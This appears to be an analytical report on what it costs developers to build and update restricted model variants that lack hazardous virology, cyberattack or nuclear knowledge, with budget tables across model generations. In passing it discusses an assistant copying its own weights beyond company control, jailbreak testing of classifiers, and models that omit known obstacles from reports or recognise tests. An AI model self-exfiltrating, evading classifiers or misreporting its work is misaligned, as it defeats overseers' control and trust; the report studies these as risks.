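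The classifiers seem to work well against ordinary misuse. When testers did not try to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks with Anthropic's setting that blocks requests instead of passing them to its usual fallback. With the fallback, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 does far better. Bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests) in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic describes its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

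Anthropic made the safeguards broad in order to make them this strong. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Fable 5 hands over most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) notes that network defenders may also struggle to use it. Alignment researchers who build sandboxes and look for security holes in them would probably trigger the cyber classifier far more often than the average customer. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, a restriction that would need to be switched off for an internal assistant.

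Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1. The company keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks that span many requests, and logs each time an employee views that traffic.

The knowledge stays in the weights, however, so anyone who stole Fable 5 would have Mythos 5. An alignment assistant that copied its own weights to a machine outside the company's control would likewise be unrestricted. Classifiers also check only the traffic that passes through them, so an agent that found another route to the model could use all of the model's knowledge of cyberattacks. A developer worried mainly about what researchers might ask the assistant to do can reasonably choose classifiers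 and save millions of dollars, but one worried about a stolen or misbehaving copy needs weights that lack the knowledge.

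## Updating the variants when a new generation ships

A developer that wants weights without the dangerous knowledge has to produce them again each time the parent model changes. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were replacing their most capable models every two to three months. The developer can mostly reuse its labels, filters and test suites, but it has to run the tests again. The cost of an update depends mainly on whether the developer has pretrained a new base model. If it has only improved the post-training, updating even a filtered variant probably costs $11 million or less. If there is a new base model, the filtered variant needs another $245 million training run.

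### How often the parent changes

| Date in 2026 | Release | What the developer has disclosed about the base |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing clear |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing clear |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "A new large language model" |
| July 23 | Claude Opus 5 | No dependence on an earlier model listed |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Nothing clear |
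| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Not a modification of a prior model |
| October 7 | Update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Nothing clear |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Post-trained version of Kimi K3 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Documented as an addendum to GPT-6 Astra |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Nothing clear |

Anthropic's strongest model changed in early April, on June 9 and on September 1, with gaps of about nine and twelve weeks. Opus 4.8 is not in that series because Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) describes it as an upgrade that still lagged Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Rojas (2026) reports the later launch in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

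It is much harder to find out which of these releases involved new pretraining. The best evidence is the training data summaries that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish, which must name any earlier model that the new one modifies. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI writes that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. It says the same in the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026).

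Taken literally, that means three new models between December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, and September 2026, or one every four to five months. But two products trained from the same unreleased base could both fit the description, since neither modifies the other. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built the whole GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, which suggests that this may have happened.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". That would make sense if GPT-6.1 and 6.2 share Astra's base, but OpenAI does not name them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, several versions may share a summary under some conditions, and the developer must update the summary when further training materially changes the summary's content.

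Anthropic discloses less. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists model dependencies as "Not applicable". *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by AIAL, a Dublin research group that grades these summaries, labels Opus 5 a new model, but that is AIAL's own interpretation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them two configurations of its latest model. Techzine's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the release as in many ways an iterative update, with better scores and comparable functions. That sounds like post-training, though it doesn't rule out a new base model.

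Of the three, only Moonshot has said plainly that a release was a post-trained version of an existing model. A fair guess is that flagship releases come three months apart and new base models six months apart, but the gap between base models could easily be four months or more than a year.

### What carries over

The labels a developer gave virology papers last year still apply. The developer can run its old blocklist and classifier on new data and give the next variant the same tests. Training recipes carry over fairly well too. Panferov and colleagues reused the first stage of Apertus's post-training for their distilled models, changing only the learning rate.

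OpenAI reused GPT-4o's pretraining data filters for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models with public weights that it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used these filters, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, to remove harmful text, especially on hazardous biology. Training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour, and the smaller one took almost ten times less.

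OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), its study of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. It still had to test the new model from the beginning. Its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattack, and an internal safety group concluded that the model still fell short of the company's "High" risk threshold. The model card doesn't compare the model with an unfiltered one, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the old filter contributed to that result.

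Neither the weights of a restricted variant nor the settings that produced them carry over to a new base model. A developer that uses unlearning to remove virology knowledge has to recheck the learning rate and loss weights, and may need a full hyperparameter search. Routing methods have the same problem. In the 5-billion-parameter GRAM run, a setting left over from smaller models distorted the results.

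Test results for one model don't carry over to another, even when the two are closely related. OpenAI saved some documentation work by publishing GPT-6.1 Terra's results as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but the addendum still covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, hallucinations and alignment. The company published a similar set of results for its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

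This retesting revealed problems in GPT-6.2 that a developer relying on GPT-6 Astra's results would have missed. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, OpenAI found the new models worse at resisting jailbreaks and had to adjust which high-risk requests they refuse. Both were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

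GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. That makes old question sets less reliable, so fine-tuning tests should probably get a larger share of the testing budget with each generation.

### Why filters age

OpenAI's old filter was easy to apply to the gpt-oss models because they were trained only on text and their knowledge ends in June 2024, a month after the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images and a million hours each of audio and video. It collected some of this data as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before the release. The most recent data almost certainly went into the last stages of training, so the filter has to run there too, and quickly.

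The most obvious reason a filter becomes outdated is that new papers are published. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from a fixed collection of papers, and a document reaches their classifier only if it contains at least two blocked terms. A paper on a newly discovered virus will usually still contain words like "pathogen", so this should happen slowly. But if a new laboratory technique comes with its own vocabulary, papers about it could enter the training data without reaching the classifier, and improving the classifier would not help. The developer has to extract terms from recent papers and add them to the list.

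Text written by models is probably a bigger problem. OpenAI generated training data for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and used specialised models to add data where it was scarce. A model trained on virology can explain it in everyday words that no blocklist contains. A classifier trained on rewritten papers might still catch such text, but it only checks what the blocklist has already flagged. Having last year's restricted variant write the synthetic data for this year's restricted base would remove most of the risk, though the data would be worse than what the parent model could write.

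Images, audio and video take more work to filter than text. OpenAI represents its audio and video partly through transcripts and captions, which a text filter can screen. Filtering a diagram of a laboratory procedure or a silent demonstration requires an image classifier, and specialists would have to label examples for it.

The most disruptive change is discovering that another subject is dangerous, because every document on it is already labeled "harmless". The developer has to define the subject, build a classifier and scan the whole corpus again, which costs between $55,000 and $4 million at Grok 4's scale by the earlier estimates. That is affordable, but every restricted base the developer has already made will have learned the subject.

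AI research may become such a subject. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer might want to remove some of that ability from its public models but keep it in an alignment assistant, which needs it. The developer would then have another variant to maintain.

Checking whether a filter has become less accurate takes little compute. If 1% of new documents are sensitive and the filter misses 2% of those, it would miss about 15 in a random sample of 75,000. If its miss rate had doubled, it would miss about 30, a large enough difference to notice. O'Brien and colleagues labelled 75,000 documents with Llama 3.3 70B, using about $30 worth of compute at Vergnes's rate. The check depends on how accurately the model labels the sample, so specialists should also look at some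 of the documents.

### What forces a rebuild

The table shows what each method requires after three kinds of change. The costs are the earlier estimates at Grok 4's scale and exclude testing, which adds roughly half a million dollars each time.

| Method | New base model | Post-training update | New restricted subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Another pretraining run, $245 million | Filtered base imitates the updated parent, $0.1 million to $11 million | New labels and another pretraining run |
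| Unlearning | New search for settings, $200,000 | Unlearning on the updated parent, $4,000 to $200,000 | New forget set and search |
| Distillation into a fresh model | New student, $37 million to $327 million | Existing student imitates the updated parent, $0.1 million to $11 million | New student |
| Branching | Part of the parent's run, plus $3 million or more per subject | Imitation, as with filtering | Unlearning until the next base |
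| GRAM | Part of the parent's run, plus $2 million to $16 million | Unknown | Unlearning until the next base |

Knowing what kind of update the parent model has had is most useful for filtering. When the parent gets better at using tools or working for long periods, the developer can keep the existing filtered base and distil the new parent's skills into it from screened task records. Redwood Research points out that a process that takes so few resources can be repeated and improved if the developer can tell whether it works.

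Starting each update from the filtered base seems better than continuing from the last variant. The screening will miss some virology, perhaps half a million tokens per update under the earlier assumptions. After five updates, a continuously trained variant would have been trained on 2.5 million of these tokens, compared with only the latest half million for one that starts over. Starting over requires repeating the whole imitation run, but even at $11 million, that is under 5% of the cost of a new filtered base.

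A post-training update can still strengthen a dangerous capability, as one did with Kimi's hacking ability, so the developer can skip a new pretraining run but not the screening or the tests.

Unlearning works almost the same way for every kind of update, because it always starts from the finished parent. Branching and GRAM work well for a new base model, since the same training run produces both the parent and the restricted variant. They work poorly when a new subject has to be restricted, but unlearning could serve as a stopgap until the next base model.

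### Continuing to pretrain the old variant

When the parent does get a new base, the developer could keep its old restricted base and train it further on new filtered text. The saving depends on how much of the new parent's compute the old base has already received. If training compute grows fivefold a year and new bases arrive every g months,

share already paid for = 5^(−g/12)

For g = 6 this share is 45%, so the developer would need only the other 55%, and a $245 million run would cost about $135 million. For g = 3 the share is 67%, and the same run would cost about $81 million.

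Those savings are upper limits, because the old base must have the same size and design as the new parent, and much of the growth in compute goes into larger models. Better training recipes also reduce the savings. If this year's recipe needs half as much compute for the same result, the old base provides 22% of what the new one needs, and the saving at six months falls from $110 million to $55 million. Reusing the old base also carries over every error from the old filter.

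A short period of training on well-chosen data can still greatly improve particular skills. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested OLMo 2 7B, an open model, at several stages of its training. After 929,000 steps of general pretraining, it solved 24% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark. After another 12,000 steps (1.3% more) on selected data, including scientific and technical material, it solved 65.5%.

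An alignment assistant needs to be good at a limited range of things, so continuing to train the old base on recent machine-learning papers and code might be a good option. But the OLMo result is for a skill that the added data was meant to improve. It doesn't show that an old base can match a new one at reasoning through an unfamiliar research problem.

### Adding the difference between two sets of weights

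Lin and colleagues studied a shortcut that needs no training at all. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version. The result, which they call a diff vector, records everything that fine-tuning changed. They then add it to the next version of the base:

new fine-tuned model ≈ new base + (old fine-tuned model − old base)

They tried this with Meta's Llama models, moving the fine-tuning of Llama 3.0 8B onto the base of Llama 3.1 8B.

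| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the difference from 3.0 | Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% |

This is impressive for a subtraction and an addition, but the method mostly carries over what the old version could do. The combined model scored almost the same on the harder mathematics as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, which scored 28.8%, and it lacks the better training that Meta gave Llama 3.1. The language results fit this pattern. Carrying over the Turkish fine-tuning raised the new model's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. Carrying over the Sinhala fine-tuning did not help, because the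 new model was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned old one.

A developer could use the same arithmetic to carry a restriction over to a new generation. It would subtract the old parent's weights from those of its unlearned copy and add the difference to the new parent's weights. If a weight was 0.50 in the old parent, 0.42 after unlearning and 0.53 in the new parent, it would become 0.53 − 0.08 = 0.45. The developer could also start from the unlearned copy and add the change between the two parents, which always gives the same result, in this case 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45.

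Nobody seems to have published a test of carrying unlearning, or any other restriction, from one version to the next this way. Lin and colleagues tested only instruction following, mathematics, science and languages. The restriction may not survive, because the operation adds the parent's latest training to an unlearned model, and further training, even on harmless material, can undo unlearning. If the parent was trained on security tasks between versions, the operation would add that training too.

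The method also works only between models whose weights are close. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from OLMo 2's training on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added the resulting weight changes from one checkpoint to another. Adding the second-to-last checkpoint's changes to the final checkpoint raised its GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly. Adding the earliest checkpoint's changes instead cut the score to 19.6%.

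A fine-tuning difference can fail to transfer even between models that are close in training time. Moving one back by 6,000 steps, across the switch from general to selected data, lowered the score from 24.4% to 22.6%, whereas direct fine-tuning gives 60.4%. Lin and colleagues found that the method works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that mixtures of their weights also work well. The receiving model has to be fairly capable too, which may explain part of that failure.

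Two separately pretrained models would not normally meet this condition. Each starts from its own random weights, so the weight in a given position has a different function in each model. A developer therefore can't expect to add the changes that reinforcement learning made to the parent, worth about $245 million, to a separately filtered base. Branching looks more promising because the restricted and unrestricted copies share almost all their pretraining. But the virology branch trains on different data at the end, much as OLMo did at its switch, and only an experiment would show whether the two copies stay close enough.

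For unlearning, the shortcut would save a few thousand dollars per update, or perhaps $200,000 if it avoided a new search. It may be more useful as a starting point for further training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their combined models further, even the one that had fallen to 19.6% reached 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. They also suggest carrying the accumulated difference from version to version and fine-tuning at each step, which raised the score from 60.4% to 67.0% on one checkpoint and by about 2 points on the last. A developer could likewise transfer a restriction first and then unlearn for a few more steps.

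### How much of the time the variant is current

Suppose a new parent arrives every g months and the restricted variant follows d months later. The variant is current, meaning that it matches the newest parent, from the moment it arrives until the next parent does. If d is no larger than g,

share of time current = 1 − d/g

At a random moment the variant is d/g generations behind on average, which also holds when d is larger than g.

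If the developer makes a variant for only every second parent model, the newest variant is current for half as much of the time, and the average lag rises by half a generation to d/g + 1/2.

| Delay d | g = 3, every parent | g = 3, every second parent | g = 6, every parent | g = 6, every second parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 83% | 42% | 92% | 46% |
| 1 month | 67% | 33% | 83% | 42% |
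| 2 months | 33% | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Unlearning takes hours or days and testing takes four weeks, so the delay d is about one month. A filtered base might take two months to pretrain and another month for imitation and testing. If a new base shipped every three months and the developer began each filtered run after the parent's release, the filtered model would always be at least one generation behind.

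Skipping every second generation halves the cost of producing variants, but researchers then have to work with an older assistant. It saves $245 million a year for filtering with a new base every six months, and a little over $1 million for unlearning with a release every three months. If d is one month, the parent of the assistant they are using would be up to seven months old instead of four when g = 3, and up to thirteen instead of seven when g = 6. Skipping makes sense for filtering if money or chips are short, but unlearning costs too little to justify the delay.

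The value of updating varies by release. Rojas, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. A company running hundreds of copies would want that saving. However, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained that the new models got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing. A developer that has to skip some generations should test each new parent model before deciding whether to skip it.

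The two kinds of update overlap. Suppose that in each six-month cycle a new base arrives in month 0 and a post-training update in month 3. A filtered run that starts in month 0 produces a variant in month 3, just as the parent changes again. Training the variant to imitate the updated parent and testing the result takes until month 4. The variant is then current for two months out of six and one release behind for the other four. An unlearned variant, with a one-month delay after each release, would be current for four months out of six.

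The developer can shorten the delay by starting work on a variant before the parent's release. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back for extra safety testing because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and a company could build its restricted variant during such a delay. But the parent may still change before release. OpenAI thinks some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 missed last-minute improvements, and a variant made from the same early version would miss them too.

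A lab also has less time to update a restricted internal assistant than the release dates suggest. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6.2 before its public release. Alignment researchers in that position would compare their restricted assistant with the parent model their colleagues already have, so for them the delay begins when the parent first works well enough to use.

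## A worked budget over three model generations

Keeping one restricted variant current for three generations costs between 0.6% and 70% as much as training its parents, provided the variant copies its skills from the parents instead of going through its own reinforcement learning. Unlearning is at the bottom of that range and full distillation is at the top. A separate filtered run costs a little over half as much as training the parents, which would add about 3% to what a large developer spends on compute.

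### The inputs

In this example, pretraining the first parent costs 100 units. At Grok 4's scale that is $245 million, so a unit is $2.45 million. The developer restricts virology, cyberattack and nuclear physics. In the simpler case it wants one variant, the alignment assistant, which lacks all three subjects. In the other case it wants four: the assistant, plus variants for a vaccine laboratory, a security company and a nuclear research institute, each of which keeps one subject. Each generation lasts six months, starting with a new base model and getting one post-training update halfway through.

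Costs double with each generation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds the same growth rate in Anthropic's spending, which is equivalent to doubling every six months. Single training runs need not grow as fast as a company's total computing power, though. Epoch AI counts GPT-5, for example, as an exception to the usual growth.

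The parent's post-training is also budgeted at 100 units. This is the least certain of the large inputs because few developers publish the split between pretraining and post-training. The benefits of post-training are easier to see. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Post-training's share could also rise if developers agree to limit pretraining. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to a proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, he warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

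| Input | Units in first generation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's pretraining | 100 | Total estimated from xAI's statements; half assigned to pretraining by assumption |
| Parent's post-training | 100 | Assumed |
| Growth per generation | × 2 | Estimated fleet growth; six-month generation assumed |
| Labelling and scanning the data | 1 | Measured on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then scaled up |
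| Unlearning, twice per generation | 0.2 per variant | Token counts measured on small models; number of trials assumed |
| Full distillation | 133 per variant | Calculated, with no saving in training text |
| UNDO, at about half of full durability | 40 per variant | Measured on toy models, with the teacher's computation added |
| Branching | 1.2 per subject in each branch | Measured at 800 million parameters |
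| Removable modules | 1 for all variants | Measured at 800 million parameters, as a 1% loss on core text |
| Copying the parent's skills, twice per generation | 5 per variant | Assumed |
| Testing twice, half a year of serving, and five staff | 1 per variant | Some prices measured; quantities assumed |

This budget assumes that every item doubles with each generation, which probably overstates the small ones. Three generations therefore cost 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 times as much as the first. Training the parent models costs 200 × 7 = 1,400 units, or $3.4 billion.

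### The totals

For one variant in the first generation, the costs are:

| Method | Labelling | Weights | Copying skills | Testing, serving and staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered run | 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 107 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Full distillation | 0 | 133 | 5 | 1 | 139 |
| UNDO | 0 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 46 |
| Branching | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Removable modules | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

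Over three generations, the filtered variant costs 107 × 7 = 749 units, or $1.8 billion. Four filtered variants share only the labelling, so they cost 1 + 4 × (100 + 5 + 1) = 425 units in the first generation and 2,975 over three. Four variants made with removable modules share the labelling and the weights, so they cost 1 + 1 + 4 × (5 + 1) = 26 units in the first generation and 182 over three, or about $450 million.

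Branching requires only slightly more resources. One branch with all three subjects becomes the parent, and the base it started from becomes the alignment assistant. The other three variants each need a single-subject branch, which brings the total for the weights to about 8 units.

The next table gives three-generation totals, first with skills copied from the parent and then with each variant going through its own reinforcement learning.

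| Method | One variant, copied skills | Four variants, copied skills | One variant, own reinforcement learning | Four variants, own reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered run | 749 | 2,975 | 1,414 | 5,635 |
| Unlearning | 8 | 34 | 8 | 34 |
| Full distillation | 973 | 3,892 | 1,638 | 6,552 |
| UNDO | 322 | 1,288 | 987 | 3,948 |
| Branching | 77 | 231 | 742 | 2,891 |
| Removable modules | 56 | 182 | 721 | 2,842 |

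Unlearning's figure doesn't change between the columns because it starts from the finished parent. It is also the only method here that mostly suppresses knowledge instead of removing it, so its low figure comes with a weaker restriction. Among the methods that aim at lasting removal, modules and branching have much lower figures than the rest. They differ from each other by 3 units in the first generation, which is well within the error of the inputs. Both require the developer to change how it trains its main model. A developer that wants lasting removal without making that change has to choose among the three rows with the highest figures.

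### Where the ranking changes

Growth per generation multiplies every row equally, so it can't change the ranking, but other inputs can. This table gives first-generation costs for one variant, with the base case in the first row.

| Assumption | Filtered run | Unlearning | Distillation | UNDO | Branching | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 107 | 1.2 | 139 | 46 | 11 | 8 |
| Own reinforcement learning, 25% of parent's training cost | 135 | 1.2 | 167 | 74 | 39 | 36 |
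| Own reinforcement learning, 50% | 202 | 1.2 | 234 | 141 | 106 | 103 |
| Own reinforcement learning, 75% | 402 | 1.2 | 434 | 341 | 306 | 303 |
| Distillation on 20% of the text | 107 | 1.2 | 33 | 46 | 11 | 8 |
| Variant half the parent's size, same text | 57 | | 89 | | | |
| Modules cost the parent 5% | 107 | 1.2 | 139 | 46 | 11 | 12 |

The post-training share matters only if the variant can't copy the parent's skills. A developer might refuse to copy them for fear of passing on the parent's misalignment. Without copying, a filtered run costs almost four times as much as modules at a 25% share. At 75% it costs only a third more, because every method except unlearning needs the same 300 units for reinforcement learning.

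Once the share is just above 50%, a filtered base that copies the parent's skills becomes cheaper than a modular model that has to repeat reinforcement learning. Nobody knows whether a modular model keeps its subjects separate through post-training. If it does, the modular variant may not need the 5 units for copying either, which would bring its cost down to 3 units, not much more than unlearning.

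The cost of distillation depends on how much text the student needs. With a full-sized student, the total is 133 × t + 6 units, where t is the share of the parent's text that the student trains on. Distillation becomes cheaper than a filtered run when t falls below 76% and cheaper than UNDO when it falls below 30%. To match branching, it would have to work with less than 4% of the text, about a third of the share that the smaller Apertus students used. UNDO's cost advantage over filtering depends on the setting used. At the setting that resisted relearning as well as filtering did, UNDO totals 86 to 113 units, roughly the cost of the filtered run.

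Making the variant smaller lowers the cost of filtering and distillation, but not of the other methods, whose variants are copies of the parent. A filtered run costs 7 units plus pretraining, so it costs the same as branching when its pretraining uses 4% of the parent's pretraining compute. A model one fifth as large as the parent, trained on one fifth of the text, would use that much. If training compute quadruples each year, parent models were trained with that amount about two years and four months earlier. OpenAI's filtered gpt-oss-120b cost less than 2 units to train. A developer that would accept an assistant of that class doesn't need any of the more elaborate methods, but most alignment researchers would rather have something closer to the parent.

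Modules lose their advantage over branching once they reduce the parent's effective pretraining compute by more than about 4%. With four variants, they keep that advantage until the loss reaches 7%. The size of the loss probably depends more on the amount of sensitive text than on the number of subjects it covers. When Roland and colleagues kept sensitive topics at a fifth of the stories and divided them among 4 to 20 modules, the core's compute ratio stayed at about 0.88. Making up this 12% loss would take 14 units. The budget for branching may need a similar addition if a large model learns sensitive subjects less well when they come last in training.

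Serving the parent could matter more than any of this. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serve customers. Each 1% that modules add to the work of serving customers would therefore cost up to $30 million per generation, or 12 units. If modules added about 8%, they would cost as much as a separate filtered run.

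In the 800-million-parameter test, three modules would have made the model about 18% larger. Modules an eighth of that size would add 2.3%, or up to 28 units, placing them between branching and UNDO. Giving ordinary customers the restricted profile would avoid this overhead, but the developer would then sell a weaker product to nearly everyone.

### How large developers divide their compute

In introducing GRAM, Roland and colleagues write that "training multiple frontier models is prohibitively expensive", and in their paper's abstract they say the same of deploying them. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that the cost is prohibitive even for two models, using the example of a developer that wants to train one with advanced virology and one without. Neither source compares the cost with a developer's budget.

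Final training runs are a small part of that budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch AI's definition of a "final run" excludes the trial runs that prepare for it. A second run can skip most of these trial runs because the developer has just shown that the training recipe works on the parent model.

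Serving customers has since become a larger part of the total. According to Epoch AI's chip-user estimates, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and half for serving in 2025, and a larger share for research in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving in 2025, based on press reports of the company's projections. The next table compares these budgets with the cost of extra pretraining, using one run of $245 million for 2025 or the first half of 2026 and two runs of $500 million for the larger annual budgets.

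| Company and period | Compute bill | Extra pretraining | Added to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $245 million | 3.6% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $245 million | 2.8% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | Nearly $40 billion | $1 billion | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, 2026 commitment | About $50 billion | $1 billion | 2.0% |

If the variant also needs its own reinforcement learning, these percentages double.

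Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, which would provide 10.4 billion chip-hours a year. All of Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours, or 2.4% of that, and pretraining alone would be about 1.2%.

Even these figures may be too high for Anthropic. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that he confirmed this includes post-training. At Grok 4's price per operation, such a model costs less than $100 million to train, and a second pretraining run would cost less than $50 million. But a developer would most want to restrict the largest models, Mythos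 and Fable, and a commenter in the thread points out that these could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

So one restricted variant is not "prohibitively expensive" for a company of this size, though the description becomes more accurate as the number of variants grows. Four separate pretraining runs would have added 11% to Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026. Pretraining all fifteen restricted profiles that four subjects allow would have added 41%, and no company would pay that for access control. Costs become prohibitive with fewer variants for smaller developers. By Denain and Wu's figures, pretraining a single variant of each model would add about 11% to research compute at MiniMax, a Chinese company.

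Whether the run is affordable also depends on whose budget it comes from. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for one week of that month. If research took two thirds of the $8.9 billion, 6% of that share is about $360 million for the half-year, and a $245 million run would use up most of it. A safety team that had to fund the run from its own allocation would be right to call it prohibitive, even though it would be a small expense for the company as a whole.

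### Cluster time and the people who run it

A developer could argue that money is the wrong measure, because it can't simply buy more of the compute a second run needs. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, when customers need the chips, so a second run would have to displace other work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. A $245 million run would have taken about 4% of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026. By that formula, losing 4% slows progress by 1 − 0.96^0.45, or 1.8%, a delay of about three days over six months.

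The formula treats all chips as interchangeable, but frontier pretraining needs a very large number of them connected to each other. Suppose the largest cluster has 100,000 H100s. Pretraining a filtered variant with half of Grok 4's chip-hours would occupy that cluster for 51 days, or 28% of a six-month generation, even though it adds only about 3% to the bill. The parent's pretraining takes another 51 days, and its reinforcement learning may need the same cluster part of the time. One filtered variant fits if the developer plans for it, but four would need 204 days, which is longer than the whole generation.

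The more such clusters a company has, the less this matters. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100s could support dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, and finds that available compute has grown relative to the size of training runs. The variant could use a smaller or older cluster, but pretraining on 25,000 H100s would take almost seven months, and the next parent would arrive before it finished.

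The few people who know how to run frontier pretraining may be harder to spare than the chips. They have to notice when a run becomes unstable, find failing hardware and decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint. No developer seems to have published how many such people it has. If there were thirty, and a second run needed ten of them for two months, it would take 11% of the group's time in each generation. A filtered run should need less attention than its parent did, since the code, settings and expected loss curve already exist. But it would need that attention while the same people were preparing the next parent, and a manager could reasonably turn it down for that reason alone. Unlearning avoids this problem. Branching and modules avoid a second large run but make the first one more complicated for the same specialists.
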